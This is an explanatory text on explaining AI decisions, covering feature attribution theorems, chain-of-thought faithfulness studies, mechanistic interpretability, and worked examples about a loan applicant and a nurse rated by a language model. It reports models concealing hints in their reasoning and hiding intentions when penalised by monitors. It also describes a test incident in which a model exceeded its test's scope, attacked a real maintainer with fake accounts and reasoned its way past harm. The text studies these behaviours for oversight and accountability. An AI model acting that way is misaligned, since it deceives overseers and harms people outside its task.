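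Disagreement between methods does not show which of them is wrong, or even that one is, since they address different questions. Nor does agreement prove that an explanation is true to the model. LIME and SHAP agree completely that Jonas's income and credit history matter equally and that both lower his score, yet someone who relied on the SHAP values would wrongly expect a better-paid job to leave him short of the cut-off. Developers can also produce agreement deliberately, and *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) gives them a way to adjust the amount of disagreement when they train the model.

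### Does altering the named factors alter the output?

Changing a factor named in the explanation and running the model again comes closest to checking faithfulness directly. The reviewer compares the new result with what the explanation led people to expect. For Jonas, SHAP attributes 20 points to income, but raising his income to €2,300 adds 30. The explanation correctly identifies income as a factor but is a poor guide to how much it matters.

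The reviewer should change unnamed factors too. If changing Jonas's address moves the score by 25 points, the explanation has left out something important.

A factor may matter even if removing it doesn't change the decision. Suppose a bank refuses anyone with either a settled default or a recent move, and Lena has both. Removing only one from her file would still leave her refused, so a reviewer who tested one factor at a time would wrongly conclude that neither mattered. The reviewer has to test combinations, at least of the main factors, to see that the decision changes when both are removed.

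Even if an explanation indicates which way the score would move, the model still has to be run again to check. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that many methods don't guarantee that the indicated direction is right. For example, suppose two models use only income. Both give Jonas 40 points at €1,800 and give 60 to every applicant in the reference group, all of whom earn more than €3,000.

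| Monthly income | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| €1,700 | 35 | 45 |
| €1,800 (Jonas) | 40 | 40 |
| €1,900 | 45 | 35 |
| Over €3,000 (reference group) | 60 | 60 |

Each model has only one input, so that input's SHAP value is the whole difference between Jonas's score and the reference score, which is −20 for both models. Yet €100 more a month would help him under model A and hurt him under model B. Nobody can tell from the −20 which model the bank uses.

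The theorem covers every attribution method with two properties. The method must be *complete*, meaning that its numbers add up to the difference from the reference, and *linear*, meaning that if the model just adds up separate effects, each input's number depends only on its own effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Suppose somebody uses the attribution to decide between two possible behaviours of the model near the applicant, such as "the score rises with income" and "the score falls". Then

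specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

where sensitivity is the guaranteed chance of recognising the second behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the guaranteed chance of recognising the first. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, which already reaches this limit.

The proof assumes that some of the reference data lie outside the range of changes the person is asking about. It also assumes that the model belongs to a family flexible enough to behave in any of the relevant ways near the applicant and compensate elsewhere, as models A and B do. Neural networks of ordinary size meet the second condition, but linear models do not, and SHAP does recover the true effect for them. The theorem also does not apply to plain gradients, which are reliable for sufficiently small changes.

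A worst-case theorem does not show whether real models behave this badly, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, including one on credit approval. They altered one input at a time and checked whether the attributions had predicted the effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost all the experiments. LIME and plain gradients did much better on some of the tabular data, but no method did well on images. The experiments did not cover tree ensembles, which most lenders would use for tabular data.

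Their alternative is to query the model directly. Suppose a neural network's output never changes faster than its input, and the reviewer wants to know whether changing one input by up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%. By their formula, five random trials would detect this with a probability of 92%. Changing ten inputs together would take about 20,000 trials. The formula doesn't apply to a tree ensemble, because its output changes in jumps. But the score can change only at values where the trees split, so the bank can find the complete effect of income on Jonas's score by testing one income between each pair of neighbouring split values.

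### Why simple models are easier to explain faithfully

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, ask what an explanation lets someone safely conclude about how the model treats other cases. Suppose a bank decides applications by income alone. It refuses Jonas, who earns €1,800, and truthfully tells him that it would approve him at €2,300. If he knows that the bank's decision tree has only one question, he can work out that it approves every income above €2,300. If the tree may have any number of questions, it might refuse someone who earns €2,310, so the explanation tells Jonas only how the bank treats an income of €2,300.

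Suppose the recipient knows what type of model the bank uses. *P* is the set of all models of that type that give the applicant the same output as the bank's model. *E* is the set of models in *P* for which the explanation would also be correct. The explanation is *informative* if, on a large enough random sample of other applications, there is some chance that the models in *E* can produce fewer patterns of outputs than the models in *P*. Otherwise, the explanation rules out no pattern on the sample that the decision had not already ruled out.

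An anchor is an if-then rule that covers the applicant's case. Its conditions might be "income below €2,000 and history below two years", and it is given with the share of cases meeting those conditions that get the same decision.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | What makes it informative |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function | Known limits on the slope and on how fast it changes |
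| SHAP | A tree of any depth, or an additive model made of such trees | A known limit on the depth of a tree |
| Counterfactual from an ordinary search | A tree of any depth, or any continuous function | A known limit on the depth of a tree |
| Anchor with exceptions | A tree of any depth | A known limit on the depth of a tree |

Two kinds of explanation are informative even for complicated models. An anchor without exceptions describes a whole region in which the decision is known. A counterfactual proven to be the closest establishes that every application closer to the original gets the same decision as the original. Ordinary search programs are not guaranteed to find the closest counterfactual. The exhaustive search described earlier for Jonas's bank comes nearer to a guarantee, but it covers only the values that the bank tested.

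Collecting more explanations does not help. Günther and colleagues prove that the negative results hold for any finite number of explanations, because a sufficiently complex model can match them all and still behave arbitrarily elsewhere.

The theorems assume a recipient who wants certainty and has only the explanation, whereas the bank has the model and can run it as often as it likes. Günther and colleagues accept that uninformative explanations can still be useful hints, for example to an engineer looking for a bug. They also limit their results to tabular data and leave language models to later work.

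The formal definition of "informative" is also easy to meet. An ensemble of 500 trees with six questions each is equivalent to one tree with up to 3,000 questions in a row. Because this limits the depth, a SHAP value for the ensemble could meet the definition, but it would rule out so little that no applicant could use it. With an additive model, the bank can avoid this problem by showing the whole curve for each input instead of one SHAP value.

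### Scoring methods against the AI Act

Sovrano and colleagues, whose ranking put SHAP first for Article 86, marked each of their ten methods from 1 to 5 for properties such as stability and converted the marks into a score between 0 and 1 for each group of provisions. The table shows the Article 86 scores for five of the methods, including RuleSHAP, which uses SHAP values to build a set of if-then rules. The overall scores for DiCE and LIME were calculated from the paper's marks and formula.

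| Method | No irrelevant factors | No missing factors | Stability | Resistance to manipulation | Brevity | Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | 4 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 0.68 |
| RuleSHAP | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.67 |
| DiCE | 5 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.40 |

For Article 13 (transparency towards deployers) and Article 14 (human oversight), the highest-scoring methods are SHAP (0.84), RuleSHAP (0.70) and partial dependence plots, which show an input's average effect (0.65). The same three methods score highest for the technical documentation required by Article 11 and Annex IV, with 0.76, 0.73 and 0.70 respectively. Methods that explain only individual outputs are not eligible for the technical documentation, because it has to describe the system as a whole.

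Anchors rank second for Article 86 despite getting the lowest possible mark for stability. The formula averages three groups of properties, and Anchors score 0.70 for faithfulness, 0.33 for robustness and 1.00 for brevity. A very short rule can therefore rank highly even if it changes from run to run. Someone who asked twice and got two different reasons would probably not think brevity made up for the inconsistency. A minimum mark for each property would have ruled Anchors out.

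The marks are the weakest part of the study. They are expert judgements, and they only compare these ten methods with each other. ChatGPT drafted them, and the researchers revised every one after reading the literature. Sovrano and colleagues checked that the rankings hold when the weight of each legal requirement changes, but this does not test the marks. If SHAP's two faithfulness marks were 3 instead of 5, its score for Article 86 would fall to 0.67 and Anchors would come first. The experiments by Bilodeau and colleagues make a lower mark defensible for anyone who wants to know what happens when an input changes. Patel's measurements, however, support ranking SHAP above LIME for stability.

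The scores can help a provider draw up a shortlist, but they are not evidence that a particular explanation complies with the Act, and Sovrano and colleagues do not say they are.

### Stating where an explanation holds

Explanation cards, the 2026 proposal by Günther and colleagues to attach a statement of limits to each explanation, build on the theory of informative explanations. The applicant in their loan example, whose bank truthfully advises her to raise her balance from $4,000 to $14,000, would probably make three assumptions that may be false:

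- *More is also fine.* She expects approval with $16,000, but the model might refuse her at that balance.
- *Other changes don't matter.* She will be older by the time she has saved the money, and that alone might change the result.
- *People like her get the same advice.* She might tell a colleague of similar age and income to save $10,000 as well, but it might not work for him.

A card replaces these assumptions with facts that the bank has checked. The paper's sample card comes from another case, a decision tree trained on old German credit data. It advises an applicant to raise his savings to 100 Deutschmarks. The advice holds for any higher amount, as long as he doesn't open a current account. His housing and other loans make no difference, but a new job or another dependant might. Applicants under 26.5 years old with no current account and savings below 100 marks get the same advice.

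The card gives a lower and an upper limit for each input. These limits form a box around the recommended application, and the model approves every application inside it. Günther and colleagues prove that a counterfactual with such a box is informative. They also propose a card for SHAP, which shows the range over which the prediction actually changes for similar people when one input varies. If that range is wide, the reader knows not to use the SHAP values to predict the effect of a change.

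The box is easy to find for a single tree, because each final branch is already a box. For an ensemble, the simplest method is to take the region where the final branches of all 500 trees overlap, but that region may be tiny. The bank would then have to report that the advice holds only for incomes between, say, €2,300 and €2,340. This would disappoint Jonas, but it would stop him from relying on the advice. A card also describes only the current model, so a bank that retrains every year cannot promise that the advice will still work after two years of saving. Future studies will need to test whether applicants understand the cards.

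### Who chooses the method

Explanations can also be manipulated. A bank that has to justify a refusal chooses the explanation method, the reference applicants and the settings, and it can see the result before sending the letter. As Jonas's case showed, comparing him with other people who have short credit histories makes income the only reason given for his refusal. A bank that doesn't want to discuss how it treats newcomers with short histories can choose that reference group, and every number in the letter will still be correct.

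Jonas could not detect any of this, because he has one letter and no access to the model. An auditor with many letters but no access to the model can only compare the letters with each other. Günther and colleagues, citing earlier research, note that checking explanations afterwards is hard even for better-equipped auditors.

The bank can limit its own freedom by fixing the method, reference group and settings before it explains any real decisions, and by recording every later change and the reason for it. If it also keeps the model version, the input data and the random seeds, an auditor can reproduce Jonas's explanation exactly, then switch to another reference group and see whether the main reason changes.

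## Asking a language model to explain itself

Because a language model can write, asking it for an explanation seems easier than rerunning it on altered inputs. Suppose Marta, a nurse, applies for a hospital job through the Hamburg recruitment agency. The agency's tool rates her CV at 58 out of 100. The lowest-rated applicant the recruiters invite has 65, so they reject her. A recruiter asks the model why Marta's rating was low, and it writes that she lacks the intensive-care experience listed in the advertisement. Her CV shows no such experience, but that may not be why the model rated it 58.

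### Why the answer is not a record

A language model produces text one fragment at a time. For each fragment, it processes all the text so far and computes how likely each possible next fragment is. When the recruiter asks her question, that text consists of the advertisement, the CV, the rating and the question. The model generates an answer from this text, as it would for any other question. It has no log of the computation that produced the rating to look up.

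A true answer is still possible in principle. While writing, the model can draw on numbers it computed when it processed the CV, and some of those numbers helped to produce the rating. But its training mostly rewarded plausible and useful text, which does not require it to report those numbers correctly. The model can write a believable reason for rejecting a nurse using only general knowledge about recruitment. The agency can test for this by changing the 58 in the transcript to 85 and asking why the rating was so high. If the model then cites Marta's long experience, it is justifying a rating it did not give.

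Unlike an explanation written afterwards, a chain of thought can affect the model's answer because the model writes it first. Each sentence of the reasoning becomes part of the text the model uses to compute what comes next. If the model writes that the job requires three years on a ward and that Marta has two, that sentence can lower her rating.

However, reasoning that comes before an answer may still be a justification for one that was, in effect, already fixed. In a 2023 study, Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning short or inserted mistakes, and the answers often stayed the same, which suggests that the reasoning had little influence on them. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) traced how models arrived at wrong answers and found more influence. It reports that models without extended reasoning were locked into the wrong answer from the start in only 1–3% of responses, and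 a reasoning model in 12.4%. But other language models that read the reasoning did poorly at identifying which steps had mattered. A recruiter who reads a page of reasoning about Marta may therefore be unable to tell which sentence lowered her rating, even if one of them did.

### Planting a hint

Researchers usually test whether a model's reasoning is faithful by adding something to the prompt that may change its answer. For example, they ask a multiple-choice question and the model answers C. They then ask again, adding that an expert thinks the answer is B. If the model switches to B, the remark probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions it.

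*CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (Dhoot, Hao and Roe, 2026) reviews the earlier results. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues found that hints in the prompt changed models' answers, but the models' explanations didn't mention the hints. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, tested reasoning models, which are trained to write out long reasoning before they answer. These models also often failed to mention hints they had used.

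The result can depend heavily on the type of hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers with 445 logic puzzles. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful hints but fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. A developer who tested only with harmful hints would have greatly overestimated how openly the model reports what influences it.

Dhoot and colleagues ran the test on 11 models from six families, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. For each model they chose 60 difficult science questions that it could usually answer correctly, so that it had no need of a hint. They then placed a wrong answer in the data surrounding each question. Their main measure is

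Δ = share of answers that follow the hint without mentioning it − share that give the same wrong answer with no hint

Every model gave the hinted answers more often with the hints than without them. Δ ranged from 0.03 for two models with published parameters, gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron 3, to 0.38 for GPT-5.5. A Δ of 0.38 means that GPT-5.5 adopted the planted answer without saying so in 38 more cases out of 100 than chance would explain.

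A model that follows many hints does not necessarily conceal many. Google's Gemini 3 Flash followed the most but was only average at concealing them, while GPT-5.5 concealed the most but followed a moderate number. An agency choosing a model should therefore ask for both figures, and ask how the tester decided whether the reasoning mentioned the hint. Dhoot and colleagues used another language model as the judge, and *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) warns that results vary with the classifier.

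Details in Marta's CV, such as her name, age or parental leave, could have the same effect as a planted hint. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) looks for such influences in simulated decisions on job interviews, loans and university places. In the hiring task, a model reads a CV and a job description and decides whether to interview the candidate. The method searches for characteristics that change the decisions significantly, then discards those the model's reasoning mentions. It detected unmentioned biases in the hiring task.

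The agency could apply the same statistics to its own test with parental leave added to copies of 500 old CVs, comparing decisions instead of average ratings. Suppose 40 candidates lose their interview and 12 gain one. The statistical test ignores the other 448 pairs because the decision did not change. If parental leave had no effect, gains and losses should be about equal, and a split as uneven as 40 to 12 would occur less than once in 1,000 tests. If the agency tests 20 characteristics, one of them is likely to look significant at the usual 5% level by chance, so it needs a stricter threshold, such as 5% divided by 20, or 0.25%. Parental leave would still be significant at that level. The agency would then search the reasoning in those 40 cases for any mention of parental leave.

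### Tasks that are too hard to do silently

Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that unfaithful reasoning has a limit. If a task is too hard for a model to do without writing out intermediate steps, those steps have to appear in the chain of thought, where someone can read them. They tested this on Google's Gemini models by replacing the simple hint with a rule that the model had to work out, such as a sum whose result pointed to the wrong answer. The models followed these hints much less often, and when they did, their reasoning often showed that they had used the hint.

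Dhoot and colleagues found the same pattern in most of their 11 models. GPT-5.5's Δ fell from 0.38 to 0.05. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many of the complex hints, but it almost always disclosed them. The largest remaining Δ was 0.17, for Qwen3.5-122B, which received a different kind of puzzle from the others. The experiment doesn't show whether models ignored complex hints because they could not solve them or because they were less willing to use them once they had to reason openly.

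Models also differ in which tasks are too hard for them to do without writing out their reasoning. Most of the 11 models needed written steps to multiply large numbers, but Opus 4.8 hardly needed them. So even if tests show that one model has to write out its reasoning to do a task, another model, or next year's version of the same one, may not have to.

The argument is much weaker for recruitment than for long technical tasks. A model can mark down a CV for parental leave without any calculation, as easily as it can adopt an answer from the surrounding data. Marta's case is therefore closer to the simple hints, the kind models most often followed without mentioning them.

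The argument matters more to developers who read a model's reasoning to catch dangerous plans before it acts on them. In 2025, Korbak and colleagues, from several AI laboratories and research organisations, called this a "new and fragile opportunity" in the title of a paper on keeping reasoning readable. It is fragile partly because penalising a model for what a monitor reads in its reasoning can make the model hide its intentions while continuing to misbehave, as Baker and colleagues found the same year. OpenAI researchers had more encouraging results for ordinary training. According to *AI Observability for Large Language Model Systems* (2026), they found across 13 evaluations that reinforcement learning at current scales had not made reasoning materially harder to monitor, that longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor, and that follow-up questions helped considerably.

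That last finding is the best argument for questioning a model after the fact. But a monitor can be useful if it flags most dangerous cases, whereas Marta needs the reason for her own rejection. A method that is right about most applicants could still give her a false reason.

### What a model can report about itself

A model can mention a hint without observing its own workings, because the hint is in the prompt and anyone who read the prompt and the answer could guess that it mattered. A report counts as self-knowledge only if it depends on the internal state it describes. Researchers can test this by changing a state inside the network, leaving the text the same, and checking whether the model's report changes to match. The agency cannot do this with a model it rents through an API.

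Training also affects whether a model discloses an influence. Dhoot and colleagues compared four successive versions of OLMo 3, a model whose developers publish its intermediate stages. After training on example answers, the model followed hints towards a planted answer most often, but it also disclosed them most often. It would often work out the right answer, note the conflict with the planted one and describe how it gave way. After the next stage, which trained it to prefer some answers over others, it followed fewer hints but concealed more of them. It tended to rework its calculation until it reached the planted answer, then present that as its own result. After the final stage, it followed even fewer hints but was no more likely to disclose them. The study covered only one family of models, so other developers' training may have different effects.

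Developers can also train models to disclose what influenced their answers. *CRoS* (2026) describes a training method that makes models acknowledge hints more often. In one example, seven models all changed a correct answer of 1 to the hinted 0. The model trained with the new method wrote that the next number should be 0 "to match the provided answer", so a reader could see why it got the answer wrong.

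### A test incident and two attempts to explain it

In July 2026, while the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing whether models could break into a simulated computer network, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real, unrelated software project. It submitted malicious code and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) states that Mythos 5 took actions beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, and the safeguards that normally block such behaviour were off.

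Mythos 5's reasoning described the people it was attacking as simulated. If it had reached that conclusion in good faith, the incident would have been a factual mistake. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that, in August, AISI was not yet sure when the model understood that it was acting in the real world. AISI and Anthropic each investigated and published their findings on 23 October.

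*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes AISI's experiments. Long tasks produce more text than a model can process at once, so the model periodically continues from a summary of its earlier work. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and inserted up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. They then let the model continue, with a simulator in place of the internet. Separately, they asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

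After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack was out of bounds and would harm a real person, but it continued the attack in every run the researchers observed, even with all 16 additions. Anthropic replayed the same incident from several points, and Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) gives the figures.

| Replay by | Starting point | What the researchers changed | Result |
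|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Just before the malicious code | Up to 16 additions about the real maintainer | Attack continued in every observed run |
| AISI | Just before the malicious code | All 16, plus an explicit instruction not to attack | Attack continued in 3 of 25 runs |
| Anthropic | Early in the task | Nothing | Attack began in 83% of runs |
| Anthropic | Early in the task | Earlier reasoning now noted possible harm to real people | Attack began in 13% |
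| Anthropic | During the attack | Nothing | Model stopped in 2% |
| Anthropic | During the attack | Transcript now showed real developers | Model stopped in 5% |

The fall from 83% to 13% is good evidence that the written reasoning affected what Mythos 5 did, at least early on. Later, information about the maintainer made little difference. Anthropic suggests "momentum", meaning that a model that has begun an attack tends to continue. This would explain why the two sets of results differ, since AISI made its changes when the attack was already under way. But "momentum" mostly describes the pattern without identifying what in the model produces it.

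AISI hypothesises that the model engaged in "motivated reasoning", reaching whatever conclusion allowed it to continue the task. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument and counted them in the models' answers about whether the maintainer was real. For example, Mythos 5 inferred from a file meant for AI coding assistants that the maintainer was himself an AI agent, although human programmers use such assistants too. All the invalid arguments supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 also used more of them than less capable Anthropic models, so a lack of ability is an unlikely explanation.

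Six of the seven models in this part of the study often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, they said attacking would cause real harm. This gap between what the models said and what they did was clear in only three models when the researchers asked just whether the maintainer was real. The chain of thought was also an unreliable warning, because the models considered harm to real people there in only 11–57% of the runs in which they attacked, depending on the model.

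Asking the model whether it rates applicants lower for taking parental leave is therefore a poor test for the Hamburg agency. The model may give a seemingly sincere no and still rate those applicants lower when it reads their CVs.

AISI did not have the details of Mythos 5's training, so it could not establish why the model's answers differed from its actions. It also had to rely heavily on text from the model it was investigating. Newer Anthropic models attacked far less. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic suggests better training may have helped, while AISI cannot rule out that the newer models behaved well because they recognised that they were being tested.

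AISI's attempt to measure that recognition shows another difficulty with questioning a model after the fact. In 2% of runs on a separate set of simulated tasks, Mythos 5's reasoning raised the possibility that it was in a test of its alignment, meaning whether it respects the limits it is given. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the task was for, it identified such a test 45% of the time. The answers alone don't show whether it had suspected a test during the task without writing that down, or only worked it out when asked.

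### Sending the model's reason to a rejected applicant

The agency should not send Marta the model's stated reason as the explanation for her rating unless it has tested that reason. The GDPR, where its right to an explanation applies, and the ICO's draft guidance both require an account of what really shaped the result. Article 86 of the AI Act will require the main elements of the decision once it covers the tool. A believable paragraph from the model doesn't establish either of these.

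If a recruiter read the model's paragraph before rejecting Marta and was persuaded by the remark about intensive care, the remark influenced the agency's decision even if it had no effect on the rating. The agency would then have to mention the remark and explain that it came from the software. It would still need to find out why Marta's rating was lower than the other applicants'.

Before using the stated reason, the agency should test it in this order:

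1. Fix the model version, the instructions and the settings, and leave the chain of thought on if the tool normally uses it.
2. Rate the unchanged CV many times, in two batches, to see how much the rating varies by itself.
3. Change only the factor that the model named, and rate the CV again.
4. Change factors that the model did not name, especially those connected with sex, age, origin or disability.
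5. Change the main factors in pairs, in case either one alone was enough to keep the rating low.

Suppose the agency rates each version of Marta's CV 50 times and gets these results for the first four steps.

| Version of the CV | Average rating | Runs at 65 or above |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged, first batch | 58 | 6 |
| Unchanged, second batch | 59 | 8 |
| Two years of intensive care added | 60 | 9 |
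| Parental leave described as a sabbatical | 67 | 35 |

Adding the experience that the model listed as missing changes the rating barely more than rerunning the same CV. Describing the leave as a sabbatical, with the same dates, would usually have got Marta an interview. The model's reason was true of her CV and relevant to the job, but it did not explain the rating.

If the results had been the other way round, the agency could have told Marta that the missing experience lowered her rating, with the test rather than the model's paragraph as its evidence. But these results point to likely discrimination, which the agency needs to deal with before it writes to her. It should have someone assess her application without the rating, and check whether the tool has treated other applicants who took parental leave the same way.

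## Looking inside a neural network

The Hamburg agency edited Marta's CV and reran the model, and so found out what had lowered her rating. Someone who has the model's parameters can also examine and alter the numbers the network computes between input and output. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability use those numbers to try to work out how a network turns its input into its output. The agency can't do this through an API, but the model's developer can, as can anyone running a model with published parameters.

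### Concepts as directions

Every layer of a language model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each fragment of text. Activations vary with the text, while the model's parameters stay fixed after training. Many activations come from neurons, units that each combine numbers from earlier in the network into one new number.

Researchers usually assume that a concept corresponds to a direction, meaning a set of proportions in which activations rise and fall together. Suppose a tiny network has two neurons but has to keep track of three facts about a CV. It could use these directions:

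| Fact in the CV | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Parental leave | 1 | 0 |
| Night shifts | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Intensive care | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To check for a fact, a later layer multiplies the two activations by the numbers in that fact's row and adds the results. If the CV mentions only night shifts, the activations are −0.5 and 0.87. The check gives 1 for night shifts and about −0.5 for each of the other facts, so a layer that ignores negative results correctly detects only night shifts. If the CV mentions two facts, the check gives about 0.5 for each of them and −1 for the missing one. If it mentions all three, the activations cancel out and every check gives zero. The arrangement works only if most facts are absent most of the time, and most concepts are indeed absent from most texts.

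Researchers call it *superposition* when a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. This would explain why they have often found neurons that respond to several unrelated things. In the example, neuron 1 is at −0.5 for both night shifts and intensive care, so nobody could tell from that neuron alone which one the CV mentions.

The example also assumes that a CV with two facts produces the sum of their directions. Much of the field depends on this assumption. Anthropic's researchers write on the Transformer Circuits Thread website that without it they would be "back to the drawing board".

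### Probes and interventions

A probe is a small classifier that estimates from the activations whether a concept is present:

probability = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · a + b)))

Here *a* is the list of activations, and a training program learns the direction *w* and the constant *b* from labelled examples. Suppose the agency ran a model with published parameters. It could label 1,000 old CVs by whether they mention parental leave, fit the probe on half of them and test it on the rest. If the probe classifies 97% of the test CVs correctly, the activations contain information about whether a CV mentions parental leave. This doesn't show that the model used that information to rate anyone, because the words "parental leave" would leave some trace in almost any network that processed them.

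To test whether the model used the information, a researcher can intervene. She runs the model again and, at a chosen layer, subtracts the part of the activations that lies along the probe's direction:

a′ = a − ((w · a) / (w · w)) w

Suppose this raises Marta's average rating from 58 to 66, while subtracting equally large amounts in random directions leaves it at 58. Then something along that direction lowered her rating. The random comparison is needed because any damage to a network can change its output. The direction might also represent career gaps in general, or motherhood, so the researcher would have to test those separately. If the rating had not changed, the leave could still have mattered, because a network can carry the same information along several routes.

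### Finding concepts without labels

A probe can find only what somebody thought to look for. A *sparse autoencoder* searches without labels. It is a second network that converts the activations *a* into a much longer list of features *f*, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the activations from those features as *â*. Training minimises

‖a − â‖² + λ Σ |fᵢ|

The first term penalises inaccurate rebuilding and the second penalises the use of many features. For the CV that mentions only night shifts, with λ at 0.1, an autoencoder with one feature for each of the three facts can rebuild the activations using a single feature at strength 1, which gives a penalty of 0.1. An autoencoder whose features were the two neurons would need strengths of −0.5 and 0.87, which gives a penalty of 0.137. Training therefore favours the autoencoder whose features match the facts.

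Afterwards, a person or another language model looks at the texts that activate a feature most strongly and gives the feature a label such as "night shifts". The label is a guess, and nothing in the training checks whether it is correct.

### Tracing one answer

Features by themselves don't show how a model reaches an answer. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, linked them into *attribution graphs*, diagrams of which features influenced which others on the way to one output. They used a relative of the autoencoder called a transcoder. It predicts a group of neurons' output from that group's input, so it can take the neurons' place. Its training minimises

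Σ ‖ŷ − y‖² + λ Σ tanh(c · ‖W‖ · f)

where *y* is the neurons' real output, *ŷ* is the prediction, *f* is a feature's strength, ‖W‖ is the size of its effect on later layers and *c* is a constant. The tanh function levels off, so a very strong feature costs little more than a moderately strong one.

A researcher then builds a graph for one prompt and one word of output:

1. Run the model and record the active features, around a hundred for each fragment of text.
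2. Add correction terms, called error nodes, for whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce.
3. Multiply each feature's strength by the weight of its connection to each later feature, to get its contribution.
4. Remove the features and connections that hardly influence the output. This typically removes nine in ten nodes, and the graph then explains about 20% less of the behaviour.
5. Group related features and label the groups by hand.
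6. Change those features in the original model and check that the output changes as the graph predicts.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied this to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model, using a transcoder with 30 million features. In one test, the model completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas with "Austin". It might have memorised a similar sentence, or first worked out that Dallas is in Texas. The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues then interfered with each group of features.

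| Change inside the model | What the model answered |
|---|---|
| None | Austin |
| Suppress the Dallas features | Capitals of other states |
| Suppress the features for naming a capital | Words that are not capitals |
| Replace the Texas features with those for California | Sacramento |

The last result is strong evidence that the model used Texas as an intermediate step, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. But the graph also contained a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model combined the two-step route with this shortcut.

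A graph can also contradict a model's explanation of how it reached an answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude adds 36 and 59. One set of features estimates the sum while another works out its last digit. When the researchers asked Claude how it got 95, it described carrying the one, the method taught in schools. It presumably learned that explanation from text written by people.

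### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even these cover only a small fraction of what the model did. Although the prompts were only tens of words long, an experienced person usually needed one to two hours to understand a graph, and longer to test it.

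The transcoder is also an imperfect substitute. Ameisen and colleagues tested the largest transcoder they built for an 18-layer research model on words that the model predicted correctly but without great confidence, and it predicted the same word half the time. The error nodes correct for these differences on a single prompt, but nobody can interpret them. When the researchers gave Claude a request, in scrambled spelling, for malicious software, error nodes made up almost the whole graph for the scrambled text, and they couldn't trace why the model had refused.

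Another omission may matter more for rating CVs. The graphs hold the network's *attention* fixed. Attention moves information from one place in the text to another. When Claude was asked what year the Second World War ended, it chose option B, 1945. The graph showed that it did so because of a feature marking the text after "(B)" as correct, but not how it had recognised 1945 as the right year. A tool that rates Marta has to compare her CV with a job advertisement several paragraphs away, and it probably uses attention for much of that comparison.

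The graphs also show only active features. If something suppressed a feature that would normally have given Marta credit for her experience, the default graph would not include it.

In May 2025 Anthropic released tools for building such graphs for models with published parameters. Researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind, replicated and extended the method. In a review of that work, Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath compare the field to biology rather than engineering, because nobody designed the mechanisms it studies.

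### Disappointing results

Autoencoders have done poorly in some practical tests. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind used them to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request that were not in the training examples. Simple probes did better and needed little computing power. The team then made fundamental research on autoencoders a lower priority. The result is only weak evidence against interpretability in general, since probes also use a model's activations. But it suggests that someone who already knows which concept to look for, as the agency does with parental leave, should start with a probe.

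*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* used artificial data with known features to test whether the features an autoencoder finds are real. Three of four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features while accounting for about 71% of the variation in the data. An autoencoder can therefore rebuild activations fairly well from features that the network doesn't use.

These methods can also produce results from networks that have learned nothing, which is the most serious problem with using them as evidence. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) lists cases in which probes, autoencoders and even causal tests gave plausible explanations of networks with random parameters. The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which standard statistics found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. The paper proposes treating each finding as a statistical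 estimate, with a margin of error, and testing it against stated alternatives. For Marta, one alternative would be that the model lowers its rating for any gap in a CV.

### Are single neurons readable after all?

In 2026 several groups returned to studying neurons directly. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as autoencoder features do. In October, Nick Cammarata went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that researchers had misread the original evidence for superposition. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped find some of that evidence.

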